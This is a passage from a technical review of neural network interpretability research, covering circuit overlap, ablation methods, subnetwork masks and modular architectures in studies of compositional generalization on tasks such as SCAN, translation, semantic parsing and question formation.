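Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, and append and prepend overlapped the most, at 0.46. Similar operations therefore appear to share more of the network, but the pairs with high overlap mostly cannot perform each other's operations. For example, the reverse circuit contains roughly 60% of the swap circuit but scores 1% on swap.

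Copying shows the opposite pattern. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as "largely embedded" in the others, but the repeat circuit, which copies well, contains only 42% of it. Some overlap would arise by chance, since all the circuits concentrate in the same blocks. If each circuit kept its actual share of each block but the selection within blocks were random, about 31% of the copy circuit would fall inside the repeat circuit. The actual overlap is therefore only modestly above chance, whereas the overlap between reverse and swap is 62%, far above the 27% expected by the same calculation.

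Other circuit studies have also found that the overlap between two circuits does not always show whether they function alike. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two automatic ways of finding circuits in GPT-2 Small. Both recovered most of the components in known circuits, but one produced circuits that were less faithful to the model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little but could often perform one another's tasks.

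### Averages and zeros give different circuits

Mondorf and colleagues repeated the search with every removed activation set to zero. Results for the two-string operations barely changed, but the single-string circuits got much worse. The repeat circuit's accuracy on its own operation fell from 86% to 23%, and the swap circuit's from 94% to 25%.

The echo, repeat and swap circuits also almost lost the ability to copy, each scoring 1% on that task. The echo and repeat circuits mainly failed to stop at the right point. Copying and repeating a string produce identical output until the first copy is complete, when copying should end and repeating should start again. At such points, the repeat circuit's faithfulness on copy was 1.00 when averages replaced the missing activations and 0.08 when zeros did. Both versions of the circuit seem able to reproduce the symbols, so repeating probably involves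 something like copying. But the 90% accuracy also depended on the replacement value.

The two searches also selected different activations. The copy circuit found with averages and the copy circuit found with zeros had an IoU of 0.19, while the copy and echo circuits found with averages had an IoU of 0.39. Changing the replacement value therefore altered the circuit more than changing the operation did.

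### Joining two circuits

Researchers can combine two masks as they would two sets. Mondorf and colleagues take the union, which keeps an activation if either circuit keeps it. They replace activations outside both circuits with the averages from the first circuit's operation, so joining the repeat circuit to the reverse circuit is not the same as joining them in the opposite order. The order would not matter if they used zeros instead of averages.

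The most striking union joins the repeat and reverse circuits. On echo, the repeat circuit alone scores 6% and the reverse circuit 0%, but their union scores 78%. The union also scores 80% on copy and 69% on repeat. However, accuracy on reverse falls from 96% to 10%, even though the union contains the whole reverse circuit.

All five reported unions involve some loss. The last column gives the largest gain on any operation other than the two whose circuits were joined, compared with the better of those two circuits alone.

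| Union (first, second) | Accuracy on first operation | Accuracy on second operation | Largest gain elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat, reverse | 86% → 69% | 96% → 10% | Echo: 6% → 78% |
| Swap, reverse | 94% → 60% | 96% → 45% | Shift: 7% → 33% |
| Swap, repeat | 94% → 84% | 86% → 0% | Reverse: 27% → 56% |
| Shift, echo | 95% → 56% | 93% → 46% | Copy: 83% → 94% |
| Reverse, echo | 96% → 80% | 93% → 6% | Swap: 8% → 27% |

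A larger circuit can do worse than a smaller one inside it because the extra activations are no longer fixed at the averages with which the smaller circuit worked. These activations also vary in the full model, but so do all the others. A union of circuits is an intermediate state that did not occur during the base model's training or the search for the masks.

In all five cases, the first operation retains more accuracy than the second. This fits the idea that the averages, which come from the first operation, carry information about which operation to perform. Running each union in both orders would test this.

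Mondorf and colleagues propose that a union shifts the activations of one circuit towards those of the other, which can turn the input into a form suited to a third operation. They see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. But no sequence of repeating and reversing turns A B C D into A B C D D, so the echo result can't come from running the two operations one after the other. The full model could already echo with 99.9% accuracy, and each of the two joined circuits contains about half of the echo circuit, so the union may have restored enough of the model for echo to work again. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would show how much of the gain is specific to reverse, but the study doesn't include this control.

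The arithmetic subnetworks in Shi and colleagues' work come closer to composition in the ordinary sense than a union of masks does, because one subnetwork's output becomes another's input, whereas a union of masks has no order of steps. Shi and colleagues computed a(a + b) by addition and then multiplication. They also ran the squaring and multiplication subnetworks side by side to get a² and ab, then passed both results to the addition subnetwork.

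A union of circuits can also lack parts that only the combined task needs. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studied models on logical tasks such as combining AND with OR. The circuits for the combined tasks included "bridge nodes" that were in neither of the simpler circuits. In one sparse model, replacing these nodes' activations with averages reduced accuracy on all five combined tasks, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. The effect was smaller or absent in other versions of the model, so bridge nodes are not always essential.

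Later work has tried to improve on the plain union. *CircuitTree* (2026) cites a study in which the union of two GPT-2 circuits largely preserved both original abilities, a more modest aim than producing a new ability. *CircuitTree* combined circuits for single speech sounds into a syllable classifier. Plain unions failed at this, partly because the circuits interfered with each other and partly because they differed in density, so the paper introduced a method that adds circuits step by step and accounts for their density.

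### Shared units or shared weights

Even a large overlap between activation masks would not show that two operations share a computation. Csordás and colleagues argue that units "can be viewed as mere 'wires'" and that the weights do the actual computing. For example, a unit might output 2p + 3q, with one operation supplying only p and another only q. Both circuits would keep the unit, but one would use the weight 2 and the other the weight 3. The activation masks would therefore overlap completely at this unit, while the masks over its weights would not overlap at all. Weight masks let Csordás and colleagues see that networks used mostly separate weights for two identical additions.

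The distinction between components and connections appears to matter in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of circuits for the same task that shared 49–67% of their components but only 4–6% of their connections. The search penalized the number of connections but not the number of components, which helps explain the size of the gap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise reports that different tasks use many of the same components but partly different connections.

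*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* went beyond counting shared units and examined what the shared attention heads do in its two GPT2-Medium tasks. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the colour task, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and later "mover" heads copy the answer. In the names task, "inhibition" heads between them steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but sent no useful signal, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time.

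The researchers then forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and one that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, but the intervention had given the model information about which answers were wrong. The response of the mover heads, which the researchers had not altered, is better evidence. These heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the names task. The path from inhibition heads to mover heads, including its weights, therefore works the same way in both tasks. But the model didn't use that path well on colours until the researchers supplied the signal.

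A component may also appear in two circuits only because almost every task needs it. Li and Subramani (2026) raise this objection to both *Circuit Compositions* and the GPT2-Medium study in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit (5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits). The difference was 29.4 points when the circuits consisted of single neurons (26.8 with the second method). Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except between two closely related question sets, but they also varied greatly from one example to the next.

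This objection is weaker against the GPT2-Medium study, which compared only attention heads. In a Llama model that Li and Subramani examined, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks. The objection is harder to judge for the string operations. Their masks select single outputs within a block, which should make overlap more informative than for whole blocks, but all ten operations are related, so no unrelated task provides a baseline. Mondorf and colleagues also test only what each circuit can do alone. They don't remove the copy circuit and check whether the model can still repeat or reverse, so they carry out only the first half of the two-part test.

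Shared units can still help predict performance. De Varda and colleagues found that language models did better on sums written in English words when their circuits for those sums overlapped more with their circuits for numerals (a correlation of 0.75 across 13 models). They caution that they can't infer which computation the shared units support. Training weight masks for the string operations on the same base model would help test whether those operations share a computation. If copying and repeating do, their masks should overlap well above chance, and removing the weights for copying should damage repeating more than an operation such as reverse.

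## Subnetworks and generalization in command, translation and parsing tasks

The string-editing circuits came from a network trained on every operation. Masks can also help explain why networks fail on combinations they were not trained on. A network might fail on "jump twice" because it never learned a general way of doing something twice, or because it learned one but can't apply it to "jump". Csordás and colleagues used masks to distinguish between these explanations. Later studies used masks to look for subnetworks that generalize better than the full network.

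### Commands with a missing verb

SCAN, the benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", has only 13 input words and six output symbols. In one of its harder splits, models train on "jump" by itself and on many combinations of other verbs, such as "walk twice", and are then tested on the combinations with "jump".

Csordás and colleagues consider two reasons networks fail on such splits. A network may have learned the right algorithm but represent "jump" in a form that the algorithm can't use. Training doesn't correct this, because the network already answers the one-word command correctly. Alternatively, the network may have no reusable algorithm, only patterns that determine when each action should appear. A new combination would then need new patterns, and new weights to detect them.

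They trained an LSTM and a transformer on SCAN's random split, which includes combinations with "jump", so the networks had all the evidence they needed to treat "jump" like other verbs. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on the training set of a harder split, and tested the resulting subnetwork on that split's test set. The "jump" split's training set contains "jump" only by itself. If "walk twice" and "jump twice" use the same weights for "twice", the mask should keep those weights because the "walk" examples depend on them. If each combination has its own weights, the mask can drop the ones for "jump twice".

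The subnetworks did much worse on the test sets than on the commands used to train the masks. They still did better than networks trained from the start on the harder split alone, though Csordás and colleagues call this advantage marginal in one sentence and significant in another. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask for the "jump" split removed almost half of the weights leading to the jump action. Csordás and colleagues infer that the network had learned to detect many separate situations that call for a jump and combined them in its last layer. They suspect that a general solution would instead treat the verb as a variable, with values such as "jump" and "walk".

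They found similar behaviour on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level questions written as text. They used five of its 56 tasks: addition and subtraction, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting terms in polynomials. For each task, they trained a transformer on easy, medium and hard questions, trained a mask on the easy ones and tested the subnetwork on the hard ones. Accuracy fell consistently, although the same rules apply at every level. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets include some easy questions, so a subnetwork could score well above zero without solving any hard ones.

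### What the size penalty may have removed

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks' solutions are probably not compositional. The experiment shows that the subnetworks lacked weights that the untrained combinations needed. But a compositional solution could also lose such weights, because mask training removes any weight its own examples don't need, and a compositional solution may need some weights only for longer or harder examples.

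In a hypothetical network, two units respond whenever the current action is a jump, whatever the rest of the command contains. Each unit has a weight of 1 to the jump output, and the network outputs a jump if the sum of their weighted activities exceeds 1. Each unit has an activity of 2 for the one-word command, but only 0.6 in a long command.

| Command | Total with both weights | Total with one weight removed |
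|---|---:|---:|
| "jump" | 4 | 2 |
| Long command with "jump" | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A mask trained on "jump" alone can drop one of these weights without causing an error, and the size penalty favors dropping it. The subnetwork then fails on the long command, even though the original network handled both commands by the same rule. The weights for "walk" would survive because the training set includes long commands with "walk". This network could therefore lose half of its jump weights too. The same could happen to weights that track the count during a long output, or that process the larger expressions in a hard mathematics question.

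Csordás and colleagues set the penalty on the full task, which guards against a penalty that is too high in general. But the full task includes examples that protect every weight the network needs, and a narrower set of examples protects fewer weights at the same penalty.

In their image experiments, Csordás and colleagues kept the omitted class's connections to the output. In the SCAN experiments, they masked the output layer but not the word representations. Restoring the output weights for "jump" would show how much of the failure came from masking them. If the network then handled "jump twice" correctly, that would mean the weights for "twice" are shared after all.

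Csordás and colleagues trained their SCAN masks on whole sets of commands rather than looking for a subnetwork that carries out a single subroutine, as Lepori and colleagues later did for insideness and contact. In SCAN, such a subroutine could be a general "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into two jumps. A network might have this subroutine and also some weights for particular combinations. One could look for the subroutine by training a mask on "twice" with every verb except "jump", removing that subnetwork and testing the rest of the network. If "jump twice" failed while "jump left" still worked, this would be evidence that the network reuses the weights for "twice". The test would not require the subnetwork to handle "jump" by itself.

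These were small networks trained from scratch, and their failures aren't representative of current language models, which recombine familiar operations in far harder problems than SCAN. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, say that transformers and large-scale training provide "substantial counterexamples" to the old argument that neural networks lack the structure for compositionality. It is harder to determine how a large model succeeds, because its training data may already contain the tested combinations.

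### Subnetworks that translate better than the full network

For this reason, Kumon and Yanaka trained small transformers from scratch in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* rather than using pretrained models. Each transformer they trained had three encoder and three decoder layers. One version translated English sentences into Japanese, and another did semantic parsing, converting each sentence into a logical formula that expresses its meaning.

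In the 80,000 training sentences, prepositional phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The generalization tests used two new patterns, in which the phrases modified either an indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or a subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". The subject pattern is probably harder because it gives the phrase a new position in the sentence as well as a new grammatical role.

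Kumon and Yanaka divided the sentences for each pattern into two parts, trained a weight mask on one and tested it on the other. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole output was right, and they averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | New pattern | Full network, new pattern | Subnetwork, new pattern | Subnetwork, familiar patterns |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% | 99.8% |
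| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% | 96.5% |
| Parsing | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Parsing | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% | 98.3% |

The full networks scored at least 99.8% on familiar patterns. Removing weights made them much better at new patterns and only slightly worse at familiar ones. The subject results for translation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.8 percentage points across the three runs.

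### Erasing grammatical features

A subnetwork could be accurate on the new patterns without using grammar to produce its answers. Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the subnetworks use grammar by erasing grammatical information from the networks' activations, as in amnesic probing. Their erasure method, LEACE, removes the information while changing the activations as little as possible. They applied it to each layer in turn so that if one layer reconstructed the information, the next erasure would remove it.

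They erased information about constituency labels, which mark where phrases begin and end, and dependency labels, which describe how words relate to each other, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. They also tried erasing this information only for prepositional phrases that modify a particular type of noun.

When Kumon and Yanaka erased all constituency or all dependency information, the subnetworks' accuracy on the indirect-object pattern fell almost to zero, except when they erased dependency information from the translation network. The subnetworks therefore relied heavily on grammar. Kumon and Yanaka expected a compositional solution to fail just as completely if they erased only the information about phrases modifying indirect objects. Accuracy did fall, but by much less. They conclude that the subnetworks partly used another method that doesn't depend on this grammatical structure,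 and so were partly non-compositional.

This conclusion depends on what a compositional solution has to represent. A network could apply one rule to every noun followed by a prepositional phrase, without recording whether the noun is an indirect object. That rule would be more general than one for indirect objects alone, yet it might survive the narrow erasure. Kumon and Yanaka also erased the information about modified nouns of every type, which tests for such a rule more directly, but they base their argument on the narrower erasure.

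Some of the erased information may also have survived in a nonlinear form. Kumon and Yanaka reply that the networks failed almost completely after the broad erasures, which suggests that they encode most of the relevant grammar linearly. They also trained linear classifiers on the encoder's final layer after each erasure. In almost every case, the classifier didn't get every word right in even one sentence. But this is a lenient test of erasure. A classifier that labels 60% of words correctly would get all ten words of a sentence right only about 0.6% of the time, if its errors were independent.

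A separate check gives better evidence that the erasures did not simply damage everything. The researchers tested whether a classifier could still translate individual words from the encoder's output, a task that requires no grammar. With the full network, the classifier translated every content word correctly in 90.1% of sentences before the erasures, 88.8% after the constituency erasure and 90.0% after the dependency erasure. The largest drop in any subnetwork was from 88.0% to 81.2%.

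The subject pattern gave almost the opposite result. Erasing constituency information about modified subjects reduced accuracy nearly as much as erasing all constituency information, so the subnetworks seem to have used the expected structure whenever they answered correctly. They therefore provide clearer evidence of a grammatical solution than the higher-scoring subnetworks do. Erasing information about modified direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetworks had learned the direct-object pattern too specifically, which interfered with applying it to subjects.

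### A slow improvement during training

Kumon and Yanaka also examined the networks at different stages of training. Accuracy rose quickly on familiar patterns but slowly on indirect objects. In translation, the subnetwork kept improving on indirect objects through all 500 epochs, but the full network improved only slightly, so the change would be easy to miss from the full network's answers alone.

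When they erased certain grammatical features from the translation subnetwork, its remaining accuracy was mostly stable after epoch 200. They infer that the network learned the non-grammatical method early and kept it, while the grammatical method continued to develop. This is plausible, but longer training may also have made it easier to build a good translator by masking the network's weights.

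Kumon and Yanaka improved the full networks by adding training sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who lives here", modify direct and indirect objects. These sentences show that an indirect object can have a modifier, but not that the modifier can be a prepositional phrase. The full networks' accuracy on the indirect-object pattern rose by about 40% in both tasks. After the researchers erased the grammatical information about modified indirect objects, accuracy was only slightly higher than without the extra sentences, so most of the gain came from a method that uses this information. This is better evidence that training can produce a grammatical solution, because the gain was achieved without a mask.

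### Whether the mask selected or learned the ability

The mask was trained on thousands of sentences with exactly the construction that the full network had never seen, and the test used new sentences with that same construction. A subnetwork's score of 91.4% therefore isn't evidence of compositional generalization in the usual sense, even if the original weights contained most of the ability.

Kumon and Yanaka treat the subnetworks as existing parts of the network. They cite Cao and colleagues' study of low-complexity probing as evidence that a mask doesn't learn much of a task by itself. But Kumon and Yanaka's masks covered individual weights and kept roughly 50–70% of them in each layer. Masks of about this density were the most successful on image networks with random weights, so these masks could have learned much of the task themselves. Training similar masks on untrained networks would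 be a useful control.

The results for subjects suggest that there were limits to what the masks could learn. In parsing, the same procedure reached only 12.4% accuracy on subjects, despite training on many examples of the pattern. The indirect-object masks probably succeeded because the full networks could already handle about half of those sentences. In translation, accuracy on subjects rose from 0.0% to 57.0%, which is harder to explain as the recovery of an existing ability because the full network never showed it. The weights may have contained useful parts that first formed a working solution when the mask was applied.

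Kumon and Yanaka could separate these possibilities further by testing the indirect-object masks on subjects, or on phrases nested inside other phrases. A mask that removed interference with a general rule should help with patterns absent from its own training, while one that learned to handle indirect objects would probably help much less.

### Two rules for forming a question

A study with much smaller masks gives stronger evidence that a network can contain a better solution than its answers suggest. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?". The correct rule is hierarchical and moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, whereas a simple linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

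The two rules gave the same answer for every question in the training data. They differ on sentences such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical rule moves "does". Ahuja and colleagues tested the networks on 10,000 sentences where only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer, and checked the first word of each question.

They froze a network partway through training, when it got 30% of these test sentences right, and trained masks that kept or removed whole attention heads. A mask trained on the original data removed about 80% of the heads and lowered test accuracy to 23%. A mask trained on 100 of the test sentences raised it to 100%. They trained a third mask to do well on the original data and badly on the test sentences, and its subnetwork scored 100% on familiar sentences and 0% on the test sentences.

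The network had 48 heads, so each mask consisted of 48 yes-or-no choices. That is too few to store the answers to even 100 four-way questions, so the improvement can't come from memorization. The same procedures failed on untrained networks, so the masks must rely on something the network learned in training.

A second control is even more informative because it uses a network that can do the task. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. They could no longer find a subnetwork that scored 0% on the test sentences, even after trying 128 combinations of mask settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they couldn't find a subnetwork that scored 100%. The masks therefore produced a rule only when that rule fit all the training data. A similar comparison would strengthen the translation study too.

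The evidence for the linear rule is slightly weaker than for the hierarchical one. A network that follows the linear rule scores 0% on the test sentences, but so does a network that chooses any other wrong auxiliary. The researchers trained the mask to avoid the right answer, so checking whether its errors matched the linear rule would be a stronger test.

The subnetwork that scored 0% was detectable after about 6,000 training steps. The one that scored 100% was detectable after about 9,000, when the full network still got only 5% of the test sentences right. Masks could find both for most of the remaining training, even as the full network moved closer to the hierarchical rule. Each subnetwork solves the whole task in its own way, so neither is a subroutine in the sense of structural compositionality. A subroutine solves part of a task, as the insideness and contact detectors do. A network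 can therefore contain separable solutions without dividing the task into parts.

Ahuja and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer, but with only one head per layer, on average they could not find either subnetwork by masking. They suggest that networks may need several heads to develop both solutions. The masks may also have been too coarse, since six layers with one head each allow only 64 possible subnetworks, and masking whole heads could not separate two rules that share a head.

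### A shared core in BERT

Larger pretrained networks may combine their solutions differently. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied a BERT model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often rely on a heuristic, or shortcut: if two sentences share many words, they judge that one follows from the other. This shortcut fails for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Models learn the ordinary examples first and improve on these exceptions later.

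Researchers have explained similar delays in small arithmetic networks as the result of competition between separate subnetworks. On this account, a network initially contains one solution that generalizes and another that doesn't, and its behaviour changes when it switches to the one that generalizes. This explanation predicts that the competing subnetworks use different components and that the network needs fewer components after the switch. Bhaskar and colleagues tested both predictions.

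They trained masks over BERT's attention heads and feedforward blocks, using 12 random seeds at each level of sparsity. With half of the components removed, every subnetwork stayed within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples. But accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one type of exception, sentences with an "if" clause. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply that the actor ran. Subnetworks also differed in which exceptions they handled better. The one that scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences scored 19.5% when the subject and object were swapped, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%.

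With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still got 74–76% of ordinary examples right, but almost all of them failed on nearly every type of exception. Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork that lacked more than 30% of the full model's components and still generalized as well as the full model.

This bears on the SCAN experiments. BERT handled 86.7% of the exceptions with swapped subjects and objects, but sparse subnetworks that did reasonably well on ordinary examples lost this ability. A subnetwork's failure on harder examples therefore doesn't show that the full model failed to learn them. Csordás and colleagues could reply that the missing heads are the kind of weights they were looking for, since only the exceptions need them. But components added for harder cases can also build on a shared computation, and Bhaskar and colleagues found signs of this.

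Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 of the subnetworks with 50% or 70% of the components removed. Random selection would almost never produce even one such head. The same nine were already in the subnetworks just before the model began to handle exceptions. As the model got better at exceptions, it also needed more components, contrary to the second prediction. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them mainly connect words that occur in both sentences, which is what the shortcut requires.

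If the core only implemented the shortcut, removing it should help with exceptions. Removing three of its heads had the opposite effect:

| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped | Noun in a prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
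| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| All three | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

The model depends on these heads more for the exceptions than for ordinary examples. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that other heads use the core's output to detect when the shortcut is wrong. For instance, a head that detects swapped nouns might first need information about which words the sentences share. The model would then generalize by adding to its early solution rather than replacing it.

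They also point out that removing the three heads together did more harm than the sum of the separate removals. This holds when subject and object are swapped (83.1 points against 75.8) and for prepositional phrases (62.4 against 59.9), but not for the other two types. A combined loss larger than the sum can also arise when heads back each other up, so it adds little evidence that other heads depend on these three. The large losses from removing single heads are more convincing evidence of that dependence.

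The findings conflict less with those of Ahuja and colleagues than they seem to. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks to match the full model's predictions, while Ahuja and colleagues used examples of the harder cases to search for a subnetwork that solved them. A similar search in BERT might find a smaller subnetwork that handles exceptions. The tasks also differ. A network that forms questions has to choose between two complete rules, whereas counting shared words helps in judging sentences even when it isn't enough. Bhaskar and colleagues found broadly similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but caution that models with more than seven billion weights might behave differently.

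### A circuit that replaces words by position

Researchers can also trace a solution through a network without training a mask, which avoids the risk that the mask creates the solution. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) did this for a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers. The published version, *Circuit explained*, adds experiments.

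Each problem defines its own small language, in which some symbols stand for colours and others are functions that rearrange or repeat colours. Suppose A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and an example gives "B S D" as "pink blue pink". The function S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The network has to infer what S does from the example, because its meaning changes from one problem to the next. In the published version, the network solved 94% of 2,000 new problems.

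Tang and colleagues found attention heads that carry out this procedure in three steps. One group of heads links each colour in the example's output to the position of its symbol in the input, which turns "pink blue pink" into "third, first, third" (the function symbol is second). Another group labels the colours in the question by position, so that red is first and blue is third. The decoder then reads the sequence of positions and outputs the question's colour for each one. The network thus uses positions as variables and colours as their values, much as Csordás and colleagues thought a general solution to SCAN would have to.

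To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped only the position information of two symbols inside the network. The main output head then attended to the other colour, as predicted, whereas random shuffling had no such systematic effect. The network's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads perform similar functions. Removing any single head made little difference, so a search that ablated heads one at a time could have missed the circuit. They also found almost all the same roles in a second network with three encoder and three decoder layers, although one head in that network combined two roles.

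The circuit reuses one procedure for many combinations of colours and functions, but only in a fixed format. When the researchers moved the function symbol from the middle to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned to treat the symbol in second place as the function. This helps explain why Goodale and Mascarenhas found that a similarly trained model struggled with rules slightly outside its training data. A network can have a procedure that works for any value of its variables and still fail when those variables appear in an unfamiliar place.

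## Networks whose correct modules are known in advance

Nobody knows the correct way to divide translation into parts, so a researcher who finds no modules in a translation network may have looked for the wrong ones. Researchers avoid this problem by building artificial tasks from functions they choose. They then check whether a network discovers those functions, or build the functions into the network and test whether it handles new combinations better.

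These experiments bear on three claims about modules and compositional generalization. The first is that modules are necessary, so no network generalizes without them. The second is that they are sufficient, so any network with the right modules generalizes. The third is that they only tend to accompany generalization, perhaps because the same training conditions favour both. The meaning of each claim also depends on whether "modules" refers to separate parts that a designer built in or separate functions that the network learned.

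### A shortcut through the names of objects

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, distinguish a compositional architecture from systematic behaviour. An architecture is compositional if it consists of modules that can be combined, and a network is systematic if it exploits the compositional structure in its data. A designer can guarantee that the architecture is compositional but not that the network will be systematic, because the modules first have to specialize.

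Jarvis and colleagues studied linear networks, which only multiply and add, because formulas can describe the whole course of their training. One of their datasets has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour, with each feature coded as 1 or −1. Each object also has a name, an input that is on only for that object. The network must output some of the three features and a memorized response for each object.

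A network that used only the features could learn to report size from three examples if no two were exact opposites. Three randomly chosen objects meet this condition 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. A network could instead memorize the size of each named object, but it would need to see all eight. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as finding the part of a problem that needs fewer independent examples and learning it separately from the rest.

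An ordinary linear network doesn't do this. Suppose it trains on the objects (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), where the first number is size, and each name has a strength of 2. If the weights start close to zero, training leads to these outputs for size:

| Object | Correct size | Output using features only | Output using features and names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 1, 1), seen in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
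| (1, 1, −1), new | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1, −1), new | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (−1, −1, 1), new | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

When names are available, the network gives the right answer for the training object, but 0.6 of that answer comes from the name and 0.4 from the features. A new object's name has no trained weights, so the name's 0.6 is missing from the answer. Gradient descent strengthens the weights from every input that correlates with the answer and doesn't favor the features.

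Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network mixes the two solutions in this way for every dataset of the kind they consider. Giving the features and the memorized responses separate output modules removes some of the mixing, but the module for features can still use the names. The network becomes systematic only when one module receives and has to output only the features. Adding even one memorized response to that module's outputs brings the mixing back.

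They also tested a nonlinear image network on pictures of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to report each digit and identify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of a thousand separate classes. When the two tasks shared all their layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with recognizing digits in new pictures. A network with two parallel sets of layers, each half the size, reported the digits in new pictures almost without error.

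Jarvis and colleagues say their proof shows that modularity is necessary, which is true for linear networks whose inputs contain a shortcut. But when they removed the names and the memorized responses, an undivided network trained on three of the eight objects generalized to the other five. They don't count this as systematic generalization because there was no larger problem from which to separate the features. The necessity therefore comes partly from their definition. The modular network's success also depended on the researchers deciding in advance which inputs each module should ignore.

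### Modules that training leaves unused

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested what happens when the network has to assign work to its modules itself. Each example came with a code for one of several rules. In the simplest task, the rule determined how to weight two inputs before adding them. The researchers compared four designs:

- a monolithic network, with no separate modules;
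- a modular network, whose modules decide from the whole input how much each contributes;
- a modular network that decides this from the rule code alone;
- a network with perfect specialization, in which the researchers assign one module to each rule.

They measured two ways in which a modular network can go wrong. Collapse means that some modules do little or no work. With R equally common rules and R modules, one measure of collapse is 1 − R × p, where p is the share of the work done by the least-used module. Poor specialization means that the choice of module depends too little on the rule. One measure of this is 1 − I / log R, where I is the mutual information between rule and module, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. Both measures are 0 in the ideal case. Three invented networks with four modules show why both are needed:

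| How the network uses its modules | Collapse | Lack of specialization |
|---|---:|---:|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules equally for every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module for two rules, one module unused | 1 | 0.25 |

One further measure of specialization compares the network's assignments with the nearest one-to-one assignment. Another tests whether a module is used less when a rule becomes rarer.

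Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The networks with perfect specialization usually performed best, and their advantage grew with the number of rules. Modular networks that had to learn their own assignments beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin, and monolithic networks were sometimes better when there were few rules. The learned modular networks showed both collapse and poor specialization, especially with many rules. Choosing the module from the rule code alone helped a little.

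Ordinary training often fails to specialize the modules correctly, so a modular architecture is not enough on its own. The results are weaker evidence on whether correctly specialized modules are enough for compositional generalization, because the tests on unfamiliar data used inputs with a larger spread or longer sequences and did not hold out particular combinations of rules.

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) introduces a learning rule that chooses which part of the input each module receives. The rule is meant to find the right assignment before the network learns the task. On inputs made of several small photographs, it made each module sensitive to a single photograph before any training on the task. The paper interprets this as a sign that the method improves generalization by finding the correct modules.

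### Training tasks that connect the modules

Even modules that do the right jobs may not work together. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* using hypernetworks, networks that generate the weights of another network. A "teacher" has M modules, each a matrix of weights. For each task, it scales a few modules and adds them up to form the first layer of a small network. A "student" with the same design is trained only on the inputs and outputs of these small networks and has to recover the modules from them.

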